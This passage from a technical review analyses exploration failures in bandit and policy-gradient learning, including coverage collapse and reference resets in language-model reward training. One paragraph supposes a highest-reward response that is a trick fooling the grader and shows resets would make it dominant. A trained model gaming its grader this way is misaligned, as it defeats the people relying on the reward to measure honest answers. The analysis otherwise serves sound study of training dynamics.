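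Lamberton and colleagues proved that for every constant step size the learner ends on the worse arm with positive probability, even though it moves toward the better arm on average. In the running example, where the arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, the average change in $p$ is $0.2\,\gamma\,p(1-p)$, which is positive whenever $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose that $\gamma = 0.1$, that the learner starts at $p = 0.5$, and that it happens to pull the worse arm in every round. Each payment multiplies $p$ by 0.9. The worse arm pays half the time, so the expected value of $p$ shrinks by 5 per cent per round, and its values over all rounds add up to 0.5/0.05 = 10. A finite sum has the same effect here as it does for an agent that explores at a rate of $1/t^2$: there is a positive chance that the learner never tries the better arm. If it starts at $p_0$ and the worse arm's mean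 is $\mu_2$, then

$$P(\text{settles on the worse arm}) \;\geq\; (1-p_0)^{1/(\gamma\mu_2)}.$$

In the example this is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. The bound covers only runs in which the learner never pulls the better arm. In many more runs, the learner tries the better arm a few times and still drifts to the worse one. A diffusion approximation gives a total probability of a few per cent that the learner ends up on the worse arm.

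General theorems about learning with random steps often rule out this kind of failure, because noise moves the learner away from an unstable resting point. They do not apply here because the noise and the average step are both zero at $p = 0$.

A smaller constant step makes failure less likely but never impossible. Steps that shrink over time can remove the risk entirely. With a step of $C/(n+C)$ in round $n$, Lamberton and colleagues show that the learner always finds the better arm if and only if $C \leq 1/\mu_2$, which is 2 in the example. After $n$ rounds on the worse arm, $p$ has fallen to about $n^{-C\mu_2}$, and these values have an infinite sum only if the exponent $C\mu_2$ is at most 1. Larger steps strengthen the worse arm too quickly. The choice $C = 1$ works for every pair of arms, so the designer doesn't need to know $\mu_2$. It is extremely slow, though, as a calculation that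 ignores randomness and follows the average change from $p = 0.5$ shows:

| Step size in round $n$ | Can the learner settle on the worse arm? | Rounds until $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes, in a few per cent of runs | 230 |
| $2/(n+2)$ | No | About 250,000 |
| $1/(n+1)$ | No | About 15 billion |

### Why softmax policy gradient keeps exploring

Softmax policy gradient also strengthens actions that pay, but it reduces the probability of a neglected arm much more slowly. The learner keeps a score $\theta(a)$ for each arm and chooses arms with probabilities

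$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\theta(b)}}.$$

Raising an arm's own score by a small amount raises $\log \pi(a)$ by $1 - \pi(a)$ times that amount, and raising another arm's score lowers it by $\pi(b)$ times that amount. So when arm $a_t$ pays $r_t$, policy gradient with step size $\eta$ makes the changes

$$\theta(a_t) \leftarrow \theta(a_t) + \eta\, r_t\,(1-\pi(a_t)), \qquad \theta(b) \leftarrow \theta(b) - \eta\, r_t\, \pi(b) \;\text{ for every other arm } b.$$

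With two arms, only the difference between the scores matters, so the single-parameter rule described earlier is enough. Under that rule, a reward of 1 from the worse arm lowers $\theta$ by $\eta p$. A small change in $\theta$ changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much, so when $p$ is small the reward lowers $p$ by about $\eta p^2$, whereas reward-inaction would lower it by $\gamma p$. Because of the extra factor of $p$, $1/p$ rises by only about $\eta$ per reward, and after $n$ such rewards in a row $p$ is roughly $1/(\eta n)$.

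The table compares two learners that start at $p = 0.5$, use a step size of 0.1 and see payments only from the worse arm:

| Payments from the worse arm | $p$ under reward-inaction | $p$ under policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.000013 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | About $10^{-46}$ | 0.010 |

Since $1/n$ has an infinite sum, the policy gradient learner always tries the better arm again. In the example, the worse arm gives a reward in half of the rounds, so $p$ is about $2/(\eta t)$ after $t$ rounds without trying the better arm. The chance that the learner doesn't try the better arm from round $s$ to a much later round $t$ is then about $(s/t)^{2/\eta}$, which approaches zero as $t$ grows. This requires no exploration schedule, because the learner hardly changes its policy when an action it was already almost certain to take is rewarded, so the other actions stay probable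 enough to be tried again.

### Convergence proofs and their conditions

In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved that softmax policy gradient with a small constant step size converges to the best arm with probability 1. Trying every arm forever does not by itself ensure this. Classical theory guarantees only that policy gradient approaches a point where the gradient is zero, and every deterministic policy is such a point, including "always pull the worse arm".

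Their proof combines the $1/t$ limit on how fast a probability can fall with the fact that the noise shrinks along with the gradient. The usual analysis treats the noise as constant, so designers had to shrink the step size, or control the noise in some other way, to guarantee success. When $p$ is small in the running example, the average push on $\theta$ is about $0.2\eta p$, and the average squared step, which measures the noise, is about $0.7\eta^2 p$. Both are proportional to $p$, so for a small enough $\eta$ the progress outweighs the noise however unlikely the better arm has become.

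The expected loss in round $t$ falls like $1/t$, so regret eventually grows only logarithmically, as it does for the best bandit algorithms. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that no two arms have the same mean and that the step size is small enough for the problem. The constant in the bound depends on the problem and the starting policy, and the theorem does not limit its size.

In *Small steps no more* (2025), Mei, Dai and colleagues removed the condition on the step size by showing that any constant step, however large, eventually leads to the best arm. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this result to policies that compute scores from shared features, under conditions on the features and rewards. The extension matters for language models because they can't store a separate score for each response.

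### Updates that commit too fast

These guarantees depend on the form of the update. *Natural policy gradient* rescales each step so that its size reflects the change in the policy rather than in the parameters. With exact gradients, it converges much faster than ordinary policy gradient. With two arms, the rescaling divides the step by $p(1-p)$, so a reward from the worse arm lowers $\theta$ by $\eta/(1-p)$ instead of $\eta p$. Every such reward lowers $\theta$ by at least $\eta$, and once $p$ is small, it multiplies $p$ by about $e^{-\eta}$. As under reward-inaction, $p$ then falls geometrically, and there is a positive chance that the learner never tries the better arm.

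Mei and another group of co-authors proved in 2021 that this trade-off is general. A learner that sees only the rewards of its own actions, and has no outside information about which is best, can converge to the best action with probability 1 or converge faster than $1/t$, but not both.

Trainers commonly subtract a *baseline* $b$ from each reward, so that only rewards above $b$ strengthen an action. With $b = 0.6$ in the running example, the worse arm's rewards average −0.1 after the subtraction, so a learner that keeps pulling that arm weakens it on average. Without a baseline, the learner would strengthen it. Trainers usually use baselines to reduce noise, but the least noisy baseline isn't always the best choice. Chung and co-authors (2021) constructed a three-armed problem in which natural policy gradient can settle on a worse arm with the least noisy baseline, but reaches the best arm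 with probability 1 with a noisier baseline.

In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) see a similar danger in methods that train a language model for the best of $K$ responses. Some of these methods score a response by how much it is expected to improve on $K-1$ others. This score is never negative, which corresponds to a baseline that is too low. The researchers warn that training may then move towards suboptimal actions, so they subtract a baseline that makes the scores in each batch sum to zero.

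The step size also affects regret, even for ordinary policy gradient, which finds the best arm with any constant step. Suppose that $p$ is small in the single-parameter version of the example, and consider $1/p$. A payment from the worse arm raises $1/p$ by $\eta$ and happens with probability of about 0.5. A payment from the better arm happens with probability $0.7p$ and multiplies $1/p$ by about $e^{-\eta}$. The average change in $1/p$ per round is therefore

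$$0.5\,\eta \;-\; 0.7\,(1-e^{-\eta}).$$

At $\eta = 0.1$ this is about −0.017, so the probability of choosing the better arm recovers on average. At $\eta = 1$ it is about +0.058, and that probability tends to fall further. The sign changes at $\eta \approx 0.7$. Above that value the learner still returns to the better arm eventually, but the expected waiting time is infinite, and regret grows like a power of $T$ instead of $\log T$. At $\eta = 2$ the same approximation gives a regret of order $T^{0.64}$.

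Baudry and co-authors (2025) proved that two-armed problems have a sharp threshold of this kind, which shrinks with the gap between the arms. To guarantee logarithmic regret with a constant step, a designer therefore needs some idea of the gap, which the learner is supposed to discover. Lattimore (2026) also analysed softmax policy gradient with noisy rewards, but his guarantee requires the learner to start with equal probabilities for all actions, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. Trainers of language models start from a pretrained model with very unequal probabilities and rely on this to make learning feasible.

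### Coverage and its collapse

Huang and colleagues measure a policy's coverage by the expected number of samples needed to see an optimal response. If $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of optimal responses to prompt $x$, then

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right],$$

so a smaller number means better coverage. A model with $C = 6$ on a single prompt gives an optimal response one time in six. Someone who draws 24 responses from it and keeps the one with the highest reward will get an optimal response about 99 per cent of the time without any training. One would expect reward training to succeed quickly from such a start, since good responses are already common.

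Their theorem shows that it need not. For every $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, there is a problem with one prompt and rewards between 0 and 1, and a starting model with $C = 6$, on which the following holds. The trainer runs softmax policy gradient with a separate score for each response and any step size $\eta$ up to 1/5. Each step uses the exact gradient, so no unlucky samples can mislead the learner. The trainer may also add a penalty of any strength for moving away from the starting model. If the policy's expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum from step $T$ onwards, then at some earlier step $\rho$

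$$\tfrac17\, e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})} \;<\; C(\pi_\rho) \;\leq\; 3\, e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad T \;\geq\; \frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}}{630\,\eta\sqrt{\varepsilon}}.$$

Expected reward rises at every step up to $\rho$. Without the penalty, the lower bound on $T$ grows even faster, as $\frac{2}{315\,\eta}\,e^{1/(16\varepsilon)}$. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*.

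For $\varepsilon = 1/64$, the problem has 66 responses:

| Response | Reward | Starting probability | First gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 | 0.086 |
| Runner-up | 0.953 | 1/3 | 0.156 |
| 64 useless responses | 0 | 1/128 each | −0.004 each |

With exact gradients, the gradient for a response's score is its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. At the start, the best response exceeds the average reward of 0.484 by 0.516, and the second-best exceeds it by 0.469. These advantages are almost equal, but the second-best response is twice as likely, so its score rises almost twice as fast. This widens its lead in probability, so the next update favours it even more.

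Reward rises throughout this phase because nearly all the improvement comes from abandoning the useless responses, and the runner-up replaces them almost as well as the best response would. In a numerical calculation with $\eta = 0.2$ and no penalty, the best response's probability first rises slightly, to about 17 per cent, as the useless responses lose ground. After about 230 steps it has fallen to 3 per cent, the runner-up is at 93 per cent, and the average reward has climbed from 0.48 to 0.92. As the average approaches 0.953, the best response's advantage shrinks towards 0.047, and its push is this advantage times its small and falling probability. The calculation suggests that the best response's probability eventually drops below one in ten million and then takes more than a billion steps to recover. Somebody watching only the reward would see fast progress followed by a plateau.

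The numerical result is much worse than anything the theorem guarantees for this case. With $\eta = 0.2$, its bounds are as follows:

| $\varepsilon$ | Samples needed to see the best response at step $\rho$ | Steps needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | Between 1.06 and 22 | 0.5 |
| 1/1,000 | Between 390 and 8,100 | 680 |
| 1/10,000 | Between $10^{10}$ and $2 \times 10^{11}$ | $6 \times 10^{10}$ |

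At 1/64 the bounds are nearly vacuous, and they become significant only when the designer demands a reward very close to the maximum. The shortfall during the plateau is also small, about $3\varepsilon$. This shortfall can still matter if differences that people care about change the reward only slightly, for example if a grader gives almost full marks to a proof with a gap.

The construction needs a response that is nearly as good as the best one and starts out more likely. With a single prompt and a checker that gives only 0 or 1, every response with a positive reward is optimal. Expected reward equals the probability of an optimal response, so coverage can't get worse while reward rises. The theorem therefore applies most directly to graded rewards, such as scores from a model of human preferences. With many prompts and shared parameters, improvement on some prompts could still make responses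 to others worse, but the theorem does not cover that case.

### Never converging and converging too slowly

Coverage collapse is compatible with the convergence proofs, which guarantee that the learner reaches the best action eventually but set no useful limit on how long this takes. Analyses of softmax policy gradient typically rest on an inequality of the form

$$J^* - J(\pi) \;\leq\; c\;\frac{\lVert \nabla J(\pi)\rVert}{\pi(a^*)},$$

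where $J^*$ is the highest possible expected reward and $c$ is a constant. If the best action has a probability of 0.1, a gradient near zero implies a policy near the optimum. If its probability is $10^{-10}$, the gradient can be almost zero while the policy is far from optimal. An earlier result by Mei and co-authors had already shown that training takes long when it starts with a very unlikely best action. What Huang and colleagues add is that training can produce this situation from a good start.

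A learner that needs $10^{10}$ steps is no better than one that has locked in if the trainer stops after 10,000 steps. The reward-inaction learner with a step of 0.1 fails through bad luck, so a designer can run it several times and keep the best result. But repeating a run from the same starting model does not fix coverage collapse under exact gradients, because every run follows the same path. In practice trainers estimate gradients from samples, and once the best response has a probability of one in a million, a batch of a few thousand responses will almost never contain it.

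### Why a penalty does not prevent collapse

Trainers of language models often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They maximise

$$J(\pi) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, here the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. It seems reasonable to expect that a policy held close to a model with good coverage will keep good coverage.

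But a penalty strong enough to do this also rules out the policy the trainer wants. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward in the problem above, the best response needs a probability of at least 2/3. Its probability relative to the runner-up's must therefore rise from 1/2 to at least 2, a factor of at least 4, while its reward is only $3\varepsilon$ higher. So $e^{3\varepsilon/\beta}$ must be at least 4, which means $\beta \leq 3\varepsilon/\ln 4$. For $\varepsilon = 1/64$, the upper limit on $\beta$ is 0.034.

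A penalty this weak does little until the damage is severe. Suppose the best response has fallen to a thousandth of its original probability relative to the runner-up. The penalty then adds $0.034 \times \ln 1000$, or about 0.23, to the best response's effective advantage of 0.047. But the response's probability is by now about 0.0005, so the push on its score is still only about 0.00014. The correction grows with the logarithm of the damage, but it is multiplied by the response's probability, which shrinks in proportion to the damage.

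### Resetting the reference policy

Huang and colleagues show that a strong penalty works if the trainer repeatedly moves the reference. The trainer improves the policy under the penalty, makes the result the new reference, and starts again. If each round finds the exact optimum, the policy after $t$ rounds is

$$\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{t\, r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model. Every round multiplies each response's weight by a factor that depends only on its reward, and not on how likely it already is. The best response always gets the largest factor, so its probability never falls. With $\beta = 1$, the problem with 66 responses develops as follows:

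| Rounds completed | Probability of the best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.985 |

The penalty is about 30 times the limit for a fixed reference, yet the policy comes within 1/64 of the maximum after 30 rounds. In general, the shortfall after $T$ exact rounds is at most $\beta \ln C(\pi_{\text{base}})/T$.

Real training solves each round only approximately, and the errors accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that nearly the same bound holds if each round comes close enough to its exact optimum. For most prompts, the policy then also keeps producing optimal responses at least half as often as the starting model did. They show that for policies that are linear in fixed features, a simplified version of PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, gets close enough in about $C(\pi_{\text{base}})/\varepsilon^3$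 gradient steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Versions of the methods behind the Kimi language models have similar guarantees.

Natural policy gradient with exact gradients performs the same exact multiplicative update, but it can get stuck on a suboptimal action when it learns from one reward at a time. The resets therefore need reliable estimates, so the learner in the proofs draws a large batch of responses in each round. The guarantee holds only with high probability.

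How much resets speed up training in practice is less clear than the contrast between exponential and polynomial bounds suggests. At $\varepsilon = 1/1{,}000$, the lower bound for a fixed reference is 680 steps, while $1/\varepsilon^3$ is a billion, so the two bounds show a clear advantage only for much smaller $\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues also compared the methods numerically, using exact gradients on a modified problem with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and a starting probability of 1/16 for the best response. They chose these values to make the collapse easier to see. Training with a fixed reference first reached a reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps. Training with a reset every 100 steps took 2,911 steps, about 2.5 times faster, and training with a reset every 10 steps took 520, about 14 times faster.

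Resets help the learner find whichever response has the highest reward. Suppose the response with a reward of 1 is a trick that fools the grader, and the runner-up is an honest answer with a reward of 0.953. Coverage collapse then keeps the policy on the honest answer for a very long time, whereas resets make the trick the most likely response after 15 rounds.

Some developers, including the teams behind DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL, already reset the reference. Others, including the teams behind DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, have trained successful reasoning models without the penalty, so a method can work in practice without the condition that the proofs rely on. These systems limit the size of updates by *clipping*, which caps how much a change in a response's probability can count towards the objective. Huang and colleagues leave open whether clipping alone can preserve coverage. Their guarantees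 for complete algorithms also treat each response as a single action and assume fixed features, whereas real training changes the features. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether language models lose diversity during reward training.

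## Proofs and simulations of exploration that responds to reward

An agent that locks in has usually judged an arm on very little data and then stopped collecting more. Exploration that ignores reward, such as choosing at random with probability $1/t$, prevents this but wastes trials, because it tries unpromising arms as often as promising ones. An agent can instead use the rewards it receives to choose how often to explore and which arms to try.

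Whether this helps depends on what information the agent uses from its rewards. In the unlucky start of the running example, the better arm gave a reward of 0 on its only pull and the worse arm gave a reward of 1. An agent that looks only at averages estimates the better arm's value as 0, the same as it would after a thousand failures. An agent that also counts its samples can treat one failure as weak evidence.

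### Boltzmann exploration

Boltzmann exploration pulls each arm with probability proportional to $e^{\beta_t \hat\mu_t(a)}$, so it uses only the arms' average rewards. Designers raise $\beta_t$ over time to make the agent greedier. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* that a good schedule is hard to find because $\beta_t$ must rise quickly when the averages are accurate and slowly when they are misleading.

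Suppose that $\beta_t = c \ln t$ in the running example. Once the averages are accurate, they differ by 0.2, and the agent pulls the worse arm with a probability of about $t^{-0.2c}$. For regret to grow only logarithmically, this probability must fall like $1/t$, which requires $c = 5$. After the unlucky start, however, the better arm's average is 0 and the worse arm's is near 0.5, so the agent retries the better arm with a probability of about $t^{-0.5c}$. These probabilities sum to infinity only if $c$ is at most 2.

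| $c$ | Chance of pulling the worse arm once averages are accurate | Chance of retrying the better arm after the unlucky start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About $t^{-0.4}$ | About $t^{-1}$ | The agent always retries, but regret is about 80 after 10,000 rounds and 1,300 after a million |
| 5 | About $t^{-1}$ | About $t^{-2.5}$ | About 85 per cent of agents with this start never retry |

For comparison, the Lai and Robbins lower bound on the reward lost to exploration is about 21 units over 10,000 rounds and 32 over a million.

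Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that even an agent that knew the means exactly would explore too much if $\beta_t$ grew more slowly than $\ln(t\Delta^2)/\Delta$. They also prove that there is a two-armed problem on which regret is linear for every schedule that exceeds $2 \ln t$ from the first round on.

They conclude that any monotone schedule is suboptimal, which is more than these two results show. Their own successful schedule keeps $\beta_t$ at 1 for the first $16eK\ln T/\Delta^2$ rounds, where $K$ is the number of arms, and then jumps to $\ln(t\Delta^2)/\Delta$. This amounts to exploring and then committing. For a million rounds of the running example, the first phase lasts about 30,000 rounds. $\beta_t$ never falls under this schedule, although they describe it as non-monotone. Its main drawback is that the designer must know both the gap $\Delta$ and the number of rounds $T$.

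Their better repair gives each arm its own rate. An agent can carry out ordinary Boltzmann exploration by adding random noise $Z/\beta_t$ to every average, with $Z$ drawn separately for each arm from a Gumbel distribution, and pulling the arm with the highest total. Because $\beta_t$ is the same for all arms, the noise on a neglected arm shrinks over time although the agent has learned nothing new about it. In the repaired version, called Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, the agent scores each arm as

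$$\hat\mu(a) + \frac{C Z_a}{\sqrt{n(a)}},$$

where $n(a)$ is the number of times it has pulled that arm and $C$ is a constant. The noise now shrinks only with samples of the arm itself. With $C = 1/2$, which suits rewards between 0 and 1, the agent retries the better arm after one failure with a probability of about 0.3 per round, however many rounds it has spent on the worse arm. Regret grows at most like $(\ln T)^2/\Delta$ for each suboptimal arm, and the designer needs to know neither $\Delta$ nor $T$. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) adds a small amount of pure exploration to the original rule instead, and its regret bounds hold only if this amount is above zero.

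However, agents can avoid lock-in without tracking uncertainty. Softmax policy gradient, for example, uses the same exponential formula as Boltzmann exploration, but with learned scores in place of averages. Mei and colleagues contrast its cautious updates with the aggressive ones of Boltzmann exploration. Payoff-proportional choice, which Mayo-Wilson and colleagues compare with other strategies, also avoids lock-in. If both arms start with a weight of 1 and only the worse arm has paid since, the probability of choosing the better arm is about $2/t$ after $t$ rounds. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the agent will eventually try the better arm again. But this strategy learns slowly. In a calculation that ignores randomness, it still pulls the worse arm 7 per cent of the time after 10,000 rounds.

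### UCB1

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced UCB1, an agent whose exploration is uncertainty-directed and involves no randomness. It starts by pulling each arm once. After $n$ pulls in total, it gives each arm the index

$$\hat\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n(a)}}$$

and pulls the arm with the highest index. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It makes the index an optimistic estimate, which the arm's true mean very rarely exceeds.

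The unlucky start cannot lock UCB1 in. The table shows the case in which the worse arm stays attractive for longest, because it pays on every pull:

| Pulls so far | Index of the better arm (one failure) | Index of the worse arm (always paid) | Next pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 2.18 | Worse arm |
| 3 | 1.48 | 2.05 | Worse arm |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.96 | Worse arm |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.90 | Worse arm |
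| 6 | 1.89 | 1.85 | Better arm |

The neglected arm's index grows with $\ln n$ while its sample count stays at 1, and the other arm's bonus shrinks with every pull. The agent therefore retries the better arm by the seventh pull, and with probability 3/4 it does so on the fifth. If the retry fails too, the next one comes by the sixteenth pull. No sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 can stop the retries permanently, because an average can't exceed 1 but a neglected arm's bonus has no upper limit.

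Auer and colleagues prove that after any number of pulls $n$, regret is at most

$$8\sum_{a:\,\Delta(a)>0} \frac{\ln n}{\Delta(a)} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_a \Delta(a).$$

The proof shows that UCB1 can pull a suboptimal arm only if the best arm's average is below its mean by more than its bonus, the suboptimal arm's average is above its mean by more than its bonus, or the suboptimal arm's bonus is larger than half the gap. By Hoeffding's inequality, the first two cases are so rare that they cause only about three extra pulls in total, however long the agent runs. The bonus falls to half the gap once the agent has pulled the arm $8\ln n/\Delta^2$ times, which is about 1,840 pulls for 10,000 rounds of the running example.

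UCB1's guarantee limits regret to at most 369 over 10,000 rounds and 554 over a million. The greedy agent that starts with one sample of each arm loses at least 0.04 per round on average, which adds up to 400 over 10,000 rounds and 40,000 over a million. UCB1's guarantee is therefore only slightly better than this over 10,000 rounds, but far better over a million. It is about 17 times the Lai and Robbins figure.

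Exploration that ignores rewards can still perform best when the designer knows the problem well. Auer and colleagues tested their methods on seven bandit problems with two or ten arms, for 100,000 pulls and 100 runs each. An agent that explored at random on pull $n$ with probability proportional to $1/n$ almost always did best if they tuned the rate to the problem and gave the agent the true gap. Its performance fell quickly when the rate was badly chosen. It also did worse when there were many suboptimal arms with very different means, because it tried bad arms as often as nearly optimal ones. A variant of UCB1 that also uses the observed variance of the rewards did about as well in most cases without such tuning, but Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for it.

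### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores at random, in proportion to the agent's uncertainty. For rewards of 0 or 1, it works as follows:

1. Start with a uniform belief about each arm's mean.
2. In each round, draw one possible mean for each arm from the current beliefs. After $S$ successes and $F$ failures, the belief about an arm is a Beta$(S+1, F+1)$ distribution.
3. Pull the arm with the highest draw, and add the result to that arm's successes or failures.

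After the unlucky start, the better arm's draw is higher with probability 1/6. If the agent keeps pulling the worse arm, its belief about that arm settles near 0.5, and the chance of retrying the better arm rises to about 1/4 per round. It stays there because the belief about the better arm does not change until the agent pulls it. Five failures in a row on the better arm would reduce the chance to 1/64, but the average wait would still be only 64 rounds. Under Boltzmann exploration with a rising $\beta_t$, the chance of a retry falls simply because time passes.

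Agrawal and Goyal (2012) use the same fact in their proof in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*. Let $p$ be the probability that the better arm's draw exceeds a threshold between the two means, say 0.6. When the worse arm's draw is below the threshold, the agent is at most $(1-p)/p$ times as likely to pull the worse arm as the better one. After one failure of the better arm, $p$ is 0.16, so the agent makes on average at most 5.25 such pulls of the worse arm before it tries the better arm again. As samples of the better arm accumulate, the average of $(1-p)/p$ falls towards zero fast enough that the total reward lost to these delays is bounded.

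For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the resulting bound with $N$ arms is

$$R_T \;\leq\; (1+\varepsilon)\sum_{a:\,\Delta(a)>0}\frac{\Delta(a)\ln T}{I(\mu(a),\mu^*)} + O\!\left(\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $I$ is the relative entropy from the Lai and Robbins bound. The leading term matches that bound up to the factor $1+\varepsilon$. The theorem does not give the size of the second term. A second bound, of order $\sqrt{NT\ln T}$, holds whatever the gaps are.

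Agrawal and Goyal use the uniform prior only as a starting point for the calculation, so their theorem holds for any fixed means. Bubeck and Liu (2013) show in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* that regret, averaged over problems drawn from the agent's prior, is at most $14\sqrt{KT}$, whatever the prior. With two arms, this bound allows a loss of about 0.02 per round over a million rounds. Over 10,000 rounds it allows 0.2 per round, which is no better than always pulling the worse arm in the running example.

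Thompson sampling has also done well in practice. Agrawal and Goyal mention its use in predicting clicks on Bing's search advertisements, and earlier experiments where it handled delayed results better than other methods. They suggest that a randomising agent is less likely to repeat one bad choice while it waits for results.

### Wrong assumptions about rewards

UCB1's bonus is the right size only for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 and nobody rescales them. If one arm's first sample is 0 and the other arm averages 5, the agent won't retry the arm that gave 0 until that arm's bonus reaches 5, which takes about 270,000 rounds. The theorem also assumes that each arm's expected reward stays the same regardless of what has happened before. If an arm improves while the agent is neglecting it, UCB1 may take a very long time to detect the change, because it retries the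 arm less and less often.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues bound the regret of Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration when a designer underestimates the noise. Part of the bound contains the factor $e^{\sigma^2/2C^2}$, where $\sigma$ measures the true noise and $C$ is the designer's estimate of it. The factor is about 1.6 if $C$ equals $\sigma$, and about 3,000 if $C$ is a quarter of $\sigma$.

Thompson sampling can retry an arm only if the agent's beliefs give that arm some chance of being the best. If the prior rules out means above 0.4 for the better arm, and the agent knows that the other arm's mean reward is 0.5, every mean it samples for the better arm will be too low, and it will always choose the worse arm.

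Better exploration does not fix a badly chosen signal, and a willingness to retry an arm that once looked bad is dangerous where there are traps.

### Informative arms and large action sets

Optimism helps against decoys, such as the hypothesis that the two arms give rewards of 0.3 and 0.5 when they really give 0.7 and 0.5. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the data. Here, that hypothesis assigns 0.7 to the first arm, so the agent pulls that arm, and the rewards show which hypothesis is right.

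This works because the arm that would show which hypothesis is true is also the best arm under the more favourable hypothesis. In other problems, the most informative arm is not the best under any hypothesis. Foster and Rakhlin describe an extreme case called the cheating code. In a version with 1,024 ordinary actions, there are also ten "cheating" actions, each with an average reward of 0 or −1. These averages encode the number of the best ordinary action in binary, so pulling each cheating action a modest number of times would identify it. UCB methods avoid the cheating actions because their rewards are certain to be low, and Thompson sampling never selects them because they are suboptimal under every hypothesis. Both have to search the ordinary actions instead. *Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (2020) proves that, for problems of this type, the exploration that loses the least reward in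 the long run uses only the cheating actions.

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, show that a much simpler problem causes the same difficulty. Each arm has two features, the reward is $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ plus noise with variance 1, and the truth is $\theta = (1, 0)$. Here is a version of their example with concrete numbers:

| Arm | Features | Mean reward | What a pull reveals about $\theta_2$ |
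|---|---|---|---|
| Best | (1, 0) | 1 | Nothing |
| Near-best | (0.9999, 0.0016) | 0.9999 | Almost nothing |
| Informative | (0, 1) | 0 | A direct measurement |

The near-best arm would be the best if $\theta_2$ were above 0.0625, so the agent has to measure $\theta_2$ to that precision. In the long run, it loses the least reward by pulling the informative arm about $512 \ln n$ times, losing 1 per pull. An optimistic agent with confidence intervals of a typical width pulls that arm at most about $8 \ln n$ times, because by then it is sure that the arm is not the best. It has to get the rest of its information from the near-best arm, which takes about $200{,}000{,}000 \ln n$ pulls and loses nearly $20{,}000 \ln n$ in reward. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that the ratio between the two losses can be arbitrarily large, and argue that Thompson sampling fails in the same way.

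This is waste rather than lock-in, because the optimistic agent's regret can still grow logarithmically. Its practical importance is also doubtful, as Lattimore and Szepesvári partly concede when they ask whether analysing the long-run limit is relevant in practice. Over a million rounds, an agent that always pulled the near-best arm would lose 100 units, while one that pulled the informative arm $512 \ln n$ times would lose about 7,000. The supposedly optimal strategy loses less than always pulling the near-best arm only in runs of many millions of rounds.

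Simulations in *A Unified Approach to Translate Classical Bandit Algorithms* (2018) suggest that the loss from not seeking out an informative arm can be moderate. In one problem, neither Thompson sampling nor a version of UCB adapted to related arms ever pulled the arm that best revealed the unknown parameter. A variant that deliberately sought out this arm had the lowest regret of the versions compared. But all the UCB-style methods ended with a regret between 600 and 800, except for one that reached 2,500.

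A large number of arms is a more basic obstacle. If a UCB agent ignores how arms are related, its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of suboptimal arms. With 1,000 arms and gaps of 0.2, UCB1's regret bound over 10,000 rounds is about 368,000, although no agent could lose more than 2,000. If the arms were a language model's possible responses, UCB1 would never finish its first step, which is to try every arm once.

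### Training an agent to explore

Designers can try to have an agent learn a rule for exploration instead of programming one. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, an agent trains on many different problems and remembers its actions and rewards within each. If it can earn more by exploring early in a problem and using the results later, training on reward might teach it to do so. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) notes that training directly on reward can in principle produce optimal exploration, but that the optimisation is difficult.

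Norman and Clune (2024), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, identify one reason for the difficulty. Their agent gets 100 pulls on a ten-armed bandit. The first arm always pays 0.5. The other arms' means are redrawn for each problem from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the best of them is usually much better than 0.5, but a randomly chosen one is worse on average.

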